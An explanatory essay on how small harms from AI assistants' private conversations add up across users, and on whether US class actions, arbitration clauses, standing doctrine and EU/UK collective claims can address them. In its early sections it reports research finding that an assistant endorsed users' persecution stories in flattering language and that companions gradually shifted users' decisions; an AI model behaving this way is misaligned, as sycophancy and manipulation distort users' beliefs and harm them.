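# Measuring the total harm of many small harms in private AI conversations

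## How small harms in private AI conversations add up

An AI assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, answers questions and does tasks in conversations that are normally private. If a reply is wrong, the person may lose a few dollars, put off seeing a doctor or believe something false. Often they never trace the harm to the reply. Across all users, these harms can add up to a large total. Population-level harm is this total, whether or not anyone can identify a single victim.

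Small harms added up to large ones before AI. A bank that overcharges each of its customers by a dollar does a lot of harm in total, and courts, regulators and economists have ways of dealing with that. But the overcharge appears on every customer's statement. Private AI conversations leave much less evidence, so anyone measuring the total harm has to estimate it.

Take a hypothetical assistant that holds 1 billion conversations a week. In one conversation in 1,000 it gives wrong consumer advice: it tells someone that a shop must accept a late return, say, when the shop need not. The wrong advice raises the chance that the person loses money by 0.2, or 20 percentage points, and the loss averages $4. The harm equation puts these numbers together:

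H = N × p × q × s

N is the number of conversations. The harmful-output rate, p, is the share of conversations that contain the harmful kind of output. The counterfactual effect, q, is how much a harmful output raises the chance of a loss above what it would have been otherwise. Severity, s, is the average size of the loss when it occurs, in money, health or another stated unit.

At a rate of 0.001, a billion conversations a week produce 1 million pieces of wrong advice. At 0.2 extra losses per piece of wrong advice, that makes 200,000 extra losses. At $4 each, they total $800,000 a week, or about $41.6 million a year. No victim loses more than a few dollars, and the average harm per conversation is less than a tenth of a cent.

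The easiest term to get wrong is q, because it is a difference between two chances. Suppose 30% of the people given wrong advice lose money, but 10% of the people given wrong advice would have lost it even with correct advice because they would have missed the deadline anyway. Then q is 0.2. Someone who counted every loss that followed wrong advice would use 0.3 and get $1.2 million a week, 50% more than the true figure.

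The total also depends on what the assistant is compared with. If the same people would otherwise have searched the web, and 25% of them would have lost money that way, then q falls to 0.05 and H to $200,000. Both the larger and smaller figures are valid. The larger is the cost of the assistant's errors, and the smaller is how much worse off those people are than if they had searched the web instead. Both are gross figures, before subtracting the money that good advice saves other users.

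### How many people use AI assistants

A billion conversations a week is a modest assumption for the largest product. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), dated 31 August, reported that ChatGPT had more than 1 billion weekly active users. A month later, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at its developer conference that the number was 1.2 billion, according to Rocha's *1,2 mil milhões de pessoas usam o ChatGPT todas as semanas* (2026) in the Portuguese outlet Observador. Other companies' assistants add to this total.

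The number of separate people may be lower. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* points to a footnote in a 2025 usage study by OpenAI and academic researchers. Under the method described there, a person could be counted twice if they have two accounts or use two devices without logging in. It is unclear whether OpenAI still counts this way. Counting people twice would not change N in the harm equation, because N counts conversations, but it would distort the loss per person.

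Message counts give a second check on scale. By mid-2025, people were sending ChatGPT over 2.5 billion messages a day, or over 17.5 billion a week, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. If conversations averaged ten messages, which is only a guess, that would be about 1.75 billion conversations a week, at a time when ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users.

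### Three patterns of small harm

In the running example, about 200,000 users a week each lose about $4, and hardly any of them would spend an hour trying to get it back. The setting is fairly realistic. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, an account of that 2025 study, classifies 49% of messages as "Asking", where the user wants information or advice, and reports that about 70% of consumer use is unrelated to work. EMARKETER's *OpenAI says ChatGPT ad revenues have grown 25% in weeks* reports an OpenAI executive's statement that 20% of weekly users show "commercial intent". With a billion weekly users, that would be 200 million people a week, though "commercial intent" is an advertising term and may well include people who are only browsing.

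The second pattern is a tiny chance of a grave loss. If each of the million harmful outputs a week instead carries a one-in-a-million chance of an $800,000 loss, the equation still gives $800,000 a week, but one person bears all of it and the other 999,999 lose nothing.

One example is an assistant that feeds a user's delusions. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found some in which the assistant endorsed elaborate stories of persecution in emphatic, flattering language. Fewer than one conversation in 1,000 had severe potential to distort the user's sense of reality. The researchers mostly measured this potential, because a transcript rarely shows what the user did next, but they also found users who had adopted conspiracy theories with the assistant's approval and then acted on them. Most such conversations probably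 lead to nothing worse than a false belief, but a few could lead to a lost job or an attack on an imagined enemy.

*Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a less dramatic case, in which a user relies on a sympathetic model for mental health support and so puts off getting professional help. Many such users would recover anyway, but for a few the delay could be disastrous.

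The third pattern is an effect that exists only across the population. Sharma and colleagues imagine a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. The person is short of time and has an assistant draft a public comment. They worry that the comment may misstate the person's view. Suppose instead that it states the view well enough, but 10,000 residents use the same assistant and it uses the same few arguments each time. No resident has lost anything, but the council receives 10,000 versions of one letter and may learn less about the town than it would have from a few hundred letters that people wrote themselves.

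Opinions can converge in the same way. Suppose people place themselves on a scale from 0 to 100, with an average of 50, and conversations with an assistant move each person a tenth of the way towards 50. Nobody moves by more than 5 points, and the average stays the same, so a researcher who compared average opinion before and after would find no change. But the variance, a standard measure of spread, falls by 19%, because each person's distance from 50 shrinks to 0.9 of what it was, and 0.9 squared is 0.81.

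The harm equation does not handle this case, because no single conversation causes a loss that could serve as s. Someone has to measure the spread of beliefs directly and then argue that a narrower spread is bad. That argument is disputable, because most observers would call it a gain if people converged on a correct belief about vaccines.

The same distinction applies in law. Rare losses can give rise to a probabilistic wrong, where statistics show that some members of a group were wronged, but not which ones. Population-wide effects can give rise to an aggregate wrong, which exists only when conduct towards many people is taken together.

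In any of the patterns, harm can also build up in one person over time, but the equation treats each conversation as a separate event. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a college student who talks to an AI companion every day for months. Every reply would pass a standard safety test, but the student's decisions and emotional attachments gradually shift. Anyone counting harmful outputs in those conversations would record a p of zero and conclude that there was no harm. In cases like this, the sensible unit is a person over some months, with p as the share of people who have had the harmful course of conversation.

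### Why private outputs escape notice

When an assistant gives one person a wrong reply, no third party sees it, whereas competitors, journalists and officials can all read a false price on a poster. Even businesses with a strong interest in what users ask don't see the conversation. OpenAI, for example, chooses advertisements to fit the current conversation but says that advertisers get no access to it.

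Seeing one reply would also tell an outsider little about the next. A page of refund rules gives every customer the same text, but a chatbot that replaces it can give each customer a different answer. Replies vary with the wording of the question, what came earlier in the conversation and sometimes who the user seems to be. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research in which models changed their refusals of dangerous requests according to the user's perceived identity, and other work in which models showed more toxicity towards African American English than towards Standard American English. So an inspector who asks about refunds may get a correct answer every time, while people who phrase the question differently do not.

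Users have trouble noticing these harms. They asked because they did not know the answer, and they never see the better reply they might have had. A customer whose return is refused may blame the shop or assume that she misread something.

In feedback that Claude users chose to submit, Sharma and colleagues found that conversations the researchers had flagged as potentially disempowering (likely to distort a user's beliefs, judgments or actions) received thumbs-up ratings at an above-average rate. They acknowledge that this may reflect a real wish to defer to the assistant. The finding also concerns personal and emotional conversations more than shopping, so it may not apply to the refund case. Still, it gives a company little reason to rely on satisfaction scores to detect harm. Some users did recognise a harm later, when they regretted sending messages the assistant had drafted and said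 the words were not their own. But privacy rules confined the analysis to single transcripts, so the researchers could see regret only when users expressed it in the same chat.

AI companies hold the records of these conversations. The study of Claude needed Anthropic's data, and the 2025 study of ChatGPT, which also covered 1.5 million conversations, needed OpenAI's. In the ChatGPT study, automated tools sorted the messages and, according to OpenAI, the researchers did not read them. Most users would surely want that, but it means outsiders cannot check the labels against the text.

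Even the company has only part of the data it would need, because its records end when the conversation does. The refused return is in the shop's files and the missing $4 is in a bank's, and normally nobody has a reason or a right to link those files to the conversations.

### Which evidence informs which term

Since no single record contains the whole chain from output to loss, an estimate of H has to take its terms from different places.

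| Term | In the example | Main evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| N, conversations | 1 billion a week | The company's usage figures | How the company counts |
| p, harmful-output rate | 0.001 | Conversation logs; simulated users | Whether anyone acted on the output |
| q, counterfactual effect | 0.2 | Randomised trials; natural experiments | Whether the effect is the same in ordinary use |
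| s, severity | $4 | User reports and surveys; outside records of losses | The losses that nobody reports |

Conversation logs are the most direct evidence on p. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that logs capture what people really do, and that there are enough of them to catch rare events that a laboratory study would miss. Simulated users are programs that play the part of a person talking to the assistant. They can provide an estimate of p before a product has real users, but the estimate's accuracy depends on how well they imitate people.

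Neither method gives q. Ibrahim and colleagues stress that finding manipulative language in a reply does not establish that it influenced anybody. Establishing influence requires comparing people who received the output with similar people who did not. In a randomised trial, the researcher assigns people to the two groups at random. In a natural experiment, an event outside the researcher's control exposes some people and not others. A faulty update that reached one country a month before another might be such an event.

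User reports are most useful for estimating s, because people who complain can usually say how much the problem harmed them. Reports also reveal kinds of harm that nobody had thought to look for. They are poor for estimating p, because people don't report harms they never noticed.

How well a method detects harm depends on the pattern of harm. Suppose a trial gives wrong refund advice to 1,000 people and correct advice to another 1,000. With the figures used earlier, about 300 people in the first group and 100 in the second would lose money, a difference that would be easy to detect. If the same trial tested an output with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the expected number of disasters would be 0.001, and the trial would almost certainly find nothing, whether or not the danger was real. For grave and rare losses, investigators have to rely on case reports and very large sets of logs,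 and accept a much less certain q. For effects that exist only across a population, they need to compare whole groups and look at the spread of outcomes as well as the average.

Trials on people are slow and expensive, but researchers may not have to repeat them for every new version of a model. Ibrahim and colleagues note that once an experiment has tied a particular kind of output to a particular effect on people, others can test for that output alone. In the equation, one good measurement of q can be reused with many cheap counts of p, as long as the new model's outputs and the people reading them are similar enough to those in the experiment.

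## Why small losses rarely reach court, and what class actions change

In the running example, a shopper loses $4 because an assistant gave her wrong advice about a refund. To sue the AI company, she would have to pay a court fee, fill in forms and give up at least a few hours. She would also have to prove that the advice was wrong, that she relied on it and that she would otherwise have kept her money. If the fees and time cost her $300, which is only a guess, she ends up $296 worse off even if she wins. Lawyers call this a negative-value claim because it would cost more to bring than it could recover.

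Larger losses can have the same problem. Suppose bad advice costs a small trader $20,000, but proving that the company was careless would cost $60,000 in expert work on how it trained and tested the model. His claim also has a negative value. Disputes about AI may be especially prone to this because the evidence is technical and the company holds most of it.

Suppose the company could eliminate the wrong refund advice by spending $5 million a year on better checks. The checks would be worth having, because they would save its users $41.6 million a year. But the company would pay for them and get none of those savings, so if nobody sues, it has no financial reason to prevent the loss. The difference between the harm a company causes and what it expects to pay for that harm is called the deterrence gap. Here the gap is the full $41.6 million a year.

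The company might pay for the checks anyway, out of conscience or to protect its reputation, though reputation matters less when users don't notice the errors. Making the company pay for all the harm also wouldn't prevent every error. If the checks cost $60 million a year, the company would leave the errors in place and pay the $41.6 million. Most economists would accept that result, since the checks would cost more than the harm they prevent.

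### What pooling the claims changes

The idea that group lawsuits could close this gap goes back at least to 1941, when Kalven and Rosenfield published *The Contemporary Function of the Class Suit*. They were writing soon after the New Deal had created many new US government agencies, and they were interested in wrongs those agencies could not pursue. The victims often did not know enough to sue, or would have spent more than they could win. A later essay, *Class Actions in the Administrative State*, credits them with the first major analysis of the class action as an institution.

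In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of many with similar claims. Under the US federal rules of 1966, everyone who fits the class description in a suit for damages is normally included unless they opt out. The shopper with the $4 loss would be included without doing anything.

Pooling claims can make a case worthwhile for a lawyer who is paid a share of the winnings. With a 25% share and an even chance of winning, the lawyer would expect to earn 50 cents from the shopper's claim alone (0.5 × 0.25 × $4), but $5.2 million from a year of such losses pooled together (0.5 × 0.25 × $41.6 million). The lawyer could spend anything less than that on experts and documents and still expect a profit. Much of the cost, such as finding out why the model gets refund rules wrong, is the same for one claim as for 10 million.

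The company now has an even chance of having to pay $41.6 million, so it expects to lose $20.8 million a year, about four times the cost of the checks.

The U.S. Supreme Court endorsed this reasoning in *Amchem Products v. Windsor* (1997). It quoted an appeals court's view that the main purpose of class actions is to overcome the lack of incentive to sue alone for a small sum. But a judge must first decide that the suit may go ahead as a class action, a step called class certification. In a suit for damages, the questions class members share must "predominate over" the individual ones, and a class action must be better than the other ways of handling the dispute. The class in *Amchem* failed because its members, who had been exposed to asbestos, differed too much in their exposures and illnesses.

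Seven years later, Judge Richard Posner of the federal appeals court in Chicago applied the same reasoning to very small claims in *Carnegie v. Household Intern., Inc* (2004). About 17 million people had borrowed against their expected tax refunds, often at annual interest rates above 100%. They alleged that the tax preparer had led them to trust it as an adviser while it secretly profited from the loans. The defendants argued that a class of millions was unmanageable.

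Posner replied that without a class action there would be "zero individual suits, as only a lunatic or a fanatic sues for $30" (quoted in Klerman, *Posner and Class Actions*, 2019). He also listed ways to handle so many claims, such as holding separate trials on liability and damages or dividing the class into subclasses. At $15 to $30 each, 17 million claims total $255 million to $510 million.

### Who gets the money

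Critics say that class actions mostly benefit lawyers. In Reason's *Class Conflict* (2004), a journalist describes finding a 73-cent credit on a Visa bill from a class action against Citibank. The bank had counted payments as late if they arrived after 10 a.m. on the due date. Citibank put up $18 million. The lawyers got $9 million, later cut to $7.2 million, or 40% of the fund.

Clients normally monitor their lawyers, but nobody with 73 cents at stake will bother. That makes it easier for a lawyer to accept a bad settlement for the class in return for a good fee. Klerman describes one version of this, the "reverse auction", in which a company facing several rival class suits settles cheaply with the least effective lawyers, and the settlement ends the other suits too.

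Posner suspected collusion in an earlier round of the tax-loan case, when the defendants offered $25 million to settle everything, or about $1.47 for each of the 17 million borrowers. His court reversed the approval of that settlement in 2002. He had no proof of collusion, but he estimated that the claims were worth at least twice as much. In 2004 the court set aside another settlement, over the mortgage company Fleet's sharing of customer information. According to *Posner at his best sinking Fleet's class action settlement* (2004), Posner wondered whether the lawyers had wanted a generous fee and Fleet had wanted to "extinguish 1.4 million claims against it at no cost to itself".

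Even a good settlement may pay few people, because class members often have to send in a claim form. A speech published by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) described the response in some settlements as "astonishingly low", citing a deal with the telephone company BellSouth that supposedly offered customers $64 million. That example may have been chosen because it was bad, but a larger FTC study in 2019 also found low claim rates. Among settlements that required a claim, the median rate was 9%, and the average weighted by the number of people in each case was 4%. The rate could easily be lower for a $4 loss.

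Judges sometimes let the parties give leftover money to charities whose work is related to the case, a practice called cy pres (French for "as near as possible"). In *Frank v. Gaos*, Google agreed to pay $8.5 million to settle claims that it had passed users' search terms to other websites. Split equally among the estimated 129 million class members, the money would have come to less than seven cents each. Instead, it went to lawyers, costs, a few named plaintiffs and six outside organisations. In 2019 the Supreme Court sent the case back over a question of standing, the requirement that a person show an injury of their own. It never decided whether such a deal is fair.

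Defenders of class actions reply that deterrence does not depend on who is paid. A company that expects to pay $41.6 million has the same reason to spend $5 million on the checks whether the payment would go to users, a charity or the government. US officials once based a bill on this idea, as Marcus (2013) recounts in *The History of the Modern Class Action, Part I*. The bill, which did not become law, would have given the United States the right to sue when 40 or more people had each lost $500 or less. The officials thought that an ordinary person would not seek compensation for so little, and Marcus explains that they valued these suits for deterrence.

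This is a good reply to the complaint about charities. It is also a reason to prefer cy pres to returning unclaimed money to the company, as some settlements do. If class members claimed 9% of $41.6 million and the company kept the rest, it would pay about $3.7 million, excluding lawyers' fees, which is less than the cost of the checks.

But the same reply makes cheap settlements look worse, because a company that can end claims worth hundreds of millions of dollars for $25 million has little to fear. Posner favoured having judges estimate what the claims were worth before approving a deal. He also thought lawyers who won a lot for the class should be paid at market rates, since otherwise good lawyers would not take such cases.

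Class actions can also deter too much. In 1995 Posner refused to allow one by people with haemophilia who had caught HIV from blood products. The manufacturers had won 12 of the 13 individual cases that had gone to judgment, and he feared that they would settle a weak case rather than risk bankruptcy. If companies routinely pay more than the harm they cause, they may withdraw useful products or make them too expensive. Klerman replies that the manufacturers had probably settled the cases they expected to lose, so their record in court was poor evidence about the other claims. In any event, those plaintiffs had claims large enough to bring alone, unlike people who lose $4.

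### Contracts that rule out class actions

A company can avoid most of this with a few lines in its terms of use. An arbitration clause sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, and a class waiver is the customer's promise not to take part in a class action. If the terms include both, the shopper has to take her $4 claim to the arbitrator alone.

Some courts used to strike down class waivers for small consumer claims. California's courts did so under a state rule that the US Supreme Court considered in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011). Vincent and Liza Concepcion had signed up for phones that AT&T advertised as free, and the company charged them $30.22 in sales tax. The Court held, five to four, that the Federal Arbitration Act overrode California's rule. The majority thought the Concepcions might well do better in arbitration, because AT&T had promised at least $7,500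 to any customer who won more from the arbitrator than the company had offered. That promise helps only customers who notice the charge and complain.

*American Express v. Italian Colors Restaurant* (2013) went further. Merchants wanted to bring a competition claim that needed expert analysis costing at least several hundred thousand dollars. The most that any one of them could recover was $38,549. The Court still enforced the waiver, reasoning that the law gave the merchants a right to pursue their claim but did not guarantee that it would be worth the expense.

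For *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, Newman and Sawicki (2026) had research assistants read the terms of 86 AI tools, collected between January and May 2025. They chose the tools from a venture capital firm's list of the most visited generative AI websites and a law firm's list of products that interested its clients. Of the 86 tools, 47 (54.7%) had an arbitration clause and 44 (51.2%) had a class waiver, though a footnote gives 51% and 47%. Both sets of figures are lower than those in an earlier survey of 100 online firms in other industries, where 66% had an arbitration clause and 65% had a class waiver.

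The survey counts tools rather than users, so ChatGPT, with its billion weekly users, has the same weight as a small image editor. OpenAI's terms do include an arbitration clause. Users can opt out within 30 days of creating an account or of a change in the terms, but few are likely to. In a large study that Newman and Sawicki cite, only 0.2% of internet users clicked on the link to the terms. Most of the AI providers can also rewrite their terms whenever they like, so the difference from other industries may not last.

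Users who haven't waived class actions may still face other terms that limit their claims. About 85% of the tools had a clause meant to rule out claims for negligence, the most obvious claim over careless advice. Newman and Sawicki report that US courts increasingly enforce such clauses, but some AI tools' clauses disclaim all liability, and it is unclear whether courts will enforce those. None of these clauses binds a state attorney general, who can sue without the users.

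### One model, many different answers

If the shopper's contract allows a class action, she still needs certification, and AI affects her chances in two opposite ways.

When one system replaces many human decision-makers, people's claims become more alike. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the US Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue together over pay and promotion, largely because many different managers had made the decisions. If a single program had made all those decisions, the women's lawyers could have tested it for bias once and used the result for everyone. Tenants have made a similar argument about RealPage, alleging that its software, which recommends rents to many landlords, turned separate pricing decisions into one scheme. The defendants say that each landlord was free to ignore the recommendations.

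AI can also make claims less alike by replacing something uniform with something personal (the differentiating effect). For instance, a chatbot that replaces a shop's page of refund rules may tell one customer that the shop "must" accept a return and another that it "usually will". Even customers who type the same question can get different answers, because developers deliberately build some randomness into the replies. A judge might then have to look at the conversations one by one to decide who was misled. Human sales staff also vary in what they say, so a chatbot makes a class action harder only where it replaces something more uniform and the differences matter to the legal claim.

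Lawyers can try to avoid the problem by challenging a decision the company made before the conversations. For instance, releasing a model without testing its consumer advice is one act that affects every user. But in most areas of law, each user would still have to show that the advice was wrong and caused a loss.

Some statutes remove that last step. Illinois makes companies liable for collecting biometric data such as fingerprints without consent, whether or not the person suffers further harm. A similar law could set a fixed payment for each piece of wrong consumer advice. That would make class actions much easier, but the payments would not depend on q, the counterfactual effect. With q at 0.2, as in the running example, four out of five payments would go to people whom the advice had not made poorer.

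AI may also make the individual checks cheaper. A classifier, a program that labels conversations, could search every class member's chats for wrong refund advice. Whether a court would accept its labels depends on how judges treat statistical evidence.

For now, several prominent class suits against AI companies challenge conduct that was much the same for everyone, rather than the content of chats. In *Kahn v. Anthropic PBC*, in the Northern District of California, the plaintiffs object to the advertising of Claude Max subscriptions. Anthropic sold these plans, at $100 and $200 a month, as providing "5x or 20x more usage" than the Pro plan, which costs about $20. The multiples applied to five-hour sessions, but Claude also has weekly limits. By the plaintiffs' calculation for one model, the Max plans allowed only 3.5 and 6 times as much use per week as Pro. On 6 November 2026 the judge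 found the advertising "plausibly misleading" and let part of the case go ahead. The court has not yet certified a class.

Other suits are about data. Two ChatGPT users allege that outside companies review millions of conversations and that OpenAI therefore misled them about privacy, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. In another proposed class action, filed on 13 October 2026, a parent alleges that OpenAI took sensitive data from millions of children under terms of use that are void for minors. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Sued in Class Action Over Children's ChatGPT Data* (2026) reports that the suit seeks restitution, which would make OpenAI hand back what it gained. If a court agreed that the terms were void, OpenAI might also have trouble enforcing their arbitration clause.

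These plaintiffs don't need to show what the chatbot told any particular person or estimate how often it gave harmful answers in private chats, because everyone who visited the sales page could see the same claim about usage. But even if all three suits succeed, they won't help the shopper who lost $4 on bad advice.

### Collective claims in the EU and UK

The EU has tried to keep the benefits of group suits while reducing the risk that lawyers will run them for their own profit. Under its Representative Actions Directive, which has applied since June 2023, consumer organisations and public bodies with government approval can sue on behalf of consumers. They can seek compensation or an order to stop the conduct if a company has broken one of the EU laws on a set list, which now includes the AI Act. Each country decides whether its own consumers are included in a compensation claim automatically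 or have to sign up, but consumers from other countries always have to sign up. Very few people are likely to sign up to recover €4. The losing side normally pays the winner's legal costs, which is a serious risk for a consumer group with a small budget.

The UK has allowed opt-out claims since 2015, but only for breaches of competition law. The best known is *Merricks v Mastercard*, over card fees that shops allegedly passed on to customers. It covered more than 40 million people and began as a £14 billion claim. In 2025 it settled for £200 million, or less than £5 per person.

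Claims about data or bad advice have no equivalent procedure. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), a consumer campaigner tried to bring an older kind of group claim for about 4 million iPhone users whom Google had allegedly tracked without consent, seeking the same sum for each. The UK Supreme Court blocked the claim because he had not shown what damage any individual user had suffered.

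## Standing: who counts as injured enough to sue

US federal courts look for an injury to the individual even earlier than the UK court did in *Lloyd*. The person suing has to show standing before a judge considers whether a company broke the law. This rule comes from Article III of the US Constitution, which limits federal courts to "Cases" and "Controversies", and the Supreme Court has turned it into a three-part test. The plaintiff must show an injury that is concrete (real, not abstract), particular to the plaintiff, and either actual or imminent. The plaintiff must also show that the defendant probably caused the injury and that a court can remedy it, for instance by awarding money.

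### Ten cents is enough

The test for standing sets no minimum size for an injury. In the early 1970s, a group of law students challenged a 2.5% surcharge that nearly all US railroads wanted to add to their freight rates. They argued that the surcharge would make recycled materials more expensive to ship, so manufacturers would use less of them and the parks where the students hiked would have more litter. The government wanted to limit standing to people whom a decision affects "significantly". Justice Potter Stewart rejected that limit in *United States v. SCRAP* (1973). In a footnote, he adopted a law professor's view that an "identifiable trifle" is enough and noted that the Court had already heard cases over a $5 fine and a $1.50 poll tax.

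Later justices have treated *SCRAP* as the outer limit of the law, but they objected to the long chain of guesses linking a freight surcharge to a littered park, not to the size of the injury.

The grocery chain Fred Meyer, owned by Kroger, charged customers in Oregon a 10-cent bottle deposit on orange juice containers that did not qualify for one. In *Solano v. The Kroger Co* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, Oregon and seven other western states, treated each 10-cent charge as an injury. The company argued that the plaintiffs had caused their own injury by not asking for their money back. The court replied that the company had not told customers about the mistake or expressly offered refunds. An AI company could make the same argument about users who never complained. That argument should fail for the same reason if the company never told them about the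 error, although the ruling does not bind later courts.

A person who has standing may recover far more than they lost. In its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), which asks the Supreme Court to take the case, Kroger objects that the customers want $200 under an Oregon statute for each 10-cent deposit. The company's figures imply about 11,000 deposits, which would mean $1,100 in losses and $2.2 million in damages.

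### The false terrorist alerts

TransUnion, one of the three big US credit reporting agencies, used to sell an add-on to its credit reports that compared people's names with a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. It compared only first and last names, so it wrongly flagged thousands of people. Sergio Ramirez learned of his alert in 2011, when a Nissan dealer refused to sell him a car because of it.

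He sued on behalf of 8,185 people with the same alert in their files. A federal statute let consumers claim $100 to $1,000 each for wilful violations without proving a loss, plus punitive damages. A jury awarded the class more than $60 million, which an appeals court cut to about $40 million. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021, reproduced by FindLaw), the Supreme Court held, five to four, that only 1,853 of them had standing to claim damages for the false alerts, because TransUnion had sent their reports to lenders and other businesses during the seven months that the lawsuit covered. The other 6,332 people's alerts had stayed in the company's own files.

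Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that a broken law is not in itself an injury. Physical harm and lost money easily count as concrete. Other harms need a "close relationship" to a harm American courts have traditionally recognised, such as damage to reputation or disclosure of private information. Telling a car dealer that a customer may be a terrorist is close to defamation. An alert that nobody outside the company sees is more like an insulting letter left in the writer's desk drawer.

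The 6,332 class members also argued that TransUnion had put them at risk, because it might have sent out their reports at any time. Kavanaugh answered with the example of a woman who drives home a quarter of a mile ahead of a reckless driver. She can sue him for damages if he hits her, but not if she gets home safely, because she then has no injury to be compensated for.

Someone who faces a risk of harm that is "sufficiently imminent and substantial" can, however, seek an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, to prevent the harm. The Court left open whether people who know about a risk could claim damages for the distress it causes them. The 6,332 could not rely on this possibility, since nobody had shown that they knew about the alerts. Many of them, Kavanaugh wrote, would first learn of their "injury" when the cheque arrived. Most people who get bad advice from a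 chatbot would also first learn of their injury this way, although some of them have lost money.

The plaintiffs also made a statistical argument. Their claim covered 46 months, but the figure of 1,853 covered only seven of them. Everyone in the class had asked for a copy of their report, which people usually do when they are about to borrow or make a large purchase. So, they argued, TransUnion had probably sent out many of the other reports in the remaining 39 months. Kavanaugh called this "a serious argument" but rejected it because it did not show that any particular number of the 6,332 had suffered this harm. The plaintiffs' lawyers could have contacted those people to find out.

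The dissenters thought Congress had already settled the matter. Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by three liberal justices, argued that American courts had long heard claims for violations of private rights, with or without further harm. A copyright law of 1790, for example, let authors recover set sums without showing that they had lost money. In his view, a plaintiff needs to show more only when the defendant owes the duty to the whole community, and TransUnion owed its duties to each consumer. He also thought it was common sense that a letter calling someone a potential terrorist does harm. Justice Elena Kagan asked why it was "so speculative" that a company in the business of selling credit reports would sell one.

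The majority worried that Congress could otherwise let anyone sue anyone. For example, Congress could declare that every American has a personal right to clean air, and a resident of Hawaii could then claim damages for pollution in Maine. Private lawyers would choose which laws to enforce, a job the majority thought belonged to elected officials. Thomas's distinction between private and public duties would stop some of these suits, but probably not one based on a right that Congress had carefully worded as personal.

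Under the ruling, even if Congress set a fixed payment for wrong consumer advice from an AI, federal courts could award it only to users who suffered concrete harm from the advice. In the running example, that is about one in five of the users who received the wrong advice.

Privacy claims over chats have a better chance, because courts have long recognised intrusion into private affairs as a harm. The student article *Dangerous Digital Standing* (2025) describes suits against shops whose websites recorded customers' chats. One proposed class covered everyone in California whose chat with the clothing retailer American Eagle was recorded without consent, even if they had typed nothing sensitive. The article argues that *TransUnion* should defeat many such claims, but it acknowledges that some courts in California have let people sue even when they suffered little or no financial or reputational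 harm.

### Harm that exists only as a statistic

Suppose a consumer group has 700,000 members, and each has one conversation a week with the assistant in the running example. The chance that a conversation causes a loss is 0.001 × 0.2, or one in 5,000, so about 140 members should lose money every week. The chance that no member loses money is practically zero, but the group may not be able to name anyone who did.

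The U.S. Supreme Court's *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009) suggests that a group would lack standing if it could show only that some of its members would probably be harmed. The U.S. Forest Service had exempted small projects, such as selling timber after a fire, from rules that let the public comment and appeal. Environmental groups settled their dispute over one such sale in California and then tried to challenge the exemption in general. The Sierra Club, one of these groups, had more than 700,000 members, and the Forest Service expected to use the exemption for thousands of projects, so some members would very likely visit some of the affected forests.

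The Court held, by five votes to four, that this was not enough. Justice Antonin Scalia objected to relying on "a statistical probability that some of those members are threatened with concrete injury", which he wrote "would make a mockery of our prior cases", according to ABA Journal's *Scalia Rejects Standing Based on Affidavit of Frequent Forest Visitor*. The groups had to identify at least one member whom a specific project would harm. Otherwise, he argued, courts would have to accept an organisation's own description of what its members do.

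Justice Stephen Breyer replied that a realistic threat should be enough. He wrote that we can be almost certain snow will fall in New England this winter without knowing which towns will get it. He thought the number of members and projects made harm to some members very likely.

Breyer seems right about the probability, and the consumer group example strengthens his case, since 140 expected losses a week leave hardly any doubt. But Scalia's rule requires only one named member. If she can show that she lost $4 and is likely to be misled again, the group may be able to seek an injunction. Finding such a member is usually easy when a power station pollutes a river, but much harder when the victims do not know that anything went wrong.

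### Classes that include uninjured people

In *TransUnion*, the Supreme Court held that every class member needs an injury to collect damages, but it left open whether a judge may certify a class that includes uninjured people. Companies often settle once a judge has certified a class, so uninjured members can raise the price of a settlement even if no court would have awarded them damages.

In *Labcorp v. Davis*, the Supreme Court tried to decide whether federal courts can certify a class that includes uninjured people. Blind patients had sued Labcorp, a medical testing company, over check-in kiosks they could not use without help. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Considers Whether Federal Courts May Certify Class Actions When Some* (2025) explains that Labcorp argued many class members had never wanted to use a kiosk and so had lost nothing. The patients replied that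 one named plaintiff with standing was enough at that stage, and that the court could remove uninjured people later.

Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Dismisses Cert Petition On Uninjured Class Members As Improvidently Granted* (2025) reports that the Court dismissed the case on procedural grounds on 5 June 2025. The trial judge had changed the class definition, and Labcorp had appealed the older version. Only Kavanaugh dissented, and he would have barred damages classes that include uninjured members.

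That left the federal appeals courts divided. Kroger sorts them into three groups:

| Approach | Appeals courts | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Every class member needs standing | Second, Eighth | A class must exclude anyone who lacks it |
| A few uninjured members are acceptable | First, D.C., Third, Fourth | About 10%, nearly 13% and 32% were each too many |
| Many may be acceptable | Seventh, Ninth, Tenth, Eleventh | Up to a third, according to a dissenting Ninth Circuit judge |

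Kroger wants the Supreme Court to step in, so it has a reason to make the split look wide. The Congressional Research Service names only the Eighth Circuit as taking the strict view. The Fifth Circuit had chosen a side but withdrew that part of its decision in 2026, according to a newsletter from the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

In the refund case, a class of everyone who got the wrong advice would be 80% uninjured, far above any figure in the table. The lawyers could limit the class to people who got wrong advice and then lost money. But a third of those people would have lost it anyway, and it would be hard to tell which ones. The Ninth Circuit might accept that class, but the First Circuit almost certainly would not.

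Even the Ninth Circuit wants evidence about the whole class before trial. In *Healy v. Milliman, Inc.*, Judge Sidney Thomas (2026) considered a company that sells people's medical histories to insurers. One of its reports attributed another person's liver disease and diabetes to James Healy, who was healthy, and a life insurer turned him down. His lawyers found 311,226 reports that contained a medical warning flag and a Social Security number that did not match the applicant's. A mismatch suggests the company mixed up two people, but it could also come from a typing error or a relative's insurance policy.

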